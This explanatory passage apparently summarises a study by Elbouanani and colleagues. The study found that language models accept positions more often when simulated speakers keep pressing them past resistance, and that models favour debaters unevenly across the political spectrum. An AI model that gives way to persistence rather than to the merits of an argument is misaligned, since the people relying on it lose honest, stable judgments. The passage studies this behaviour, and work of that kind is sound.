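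Simulated speakers were far more successful than debate.org users. Elbouanani and colleagues attribute this to the simulated speakers' instructions to keep pressing the model when it resisted, whereas the debate.org users were answering another person and often moved on to a new point. Groups of speakers that did well in one setting still tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.94 between acceptance rates across 26 combinations of politics, expertise and style.

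These results concern what persuades models and would be a poor guide to what persuades people. Human voters chose winners who were spread much more evenly across the political spectrum than the debaters the models preferred. Training can also shift a model's preferences, as it did with Qwen3-8B. Because the archived debates stay the same, researchers could test each new version of a model on them to see whether its treatment of the two sides has changed.
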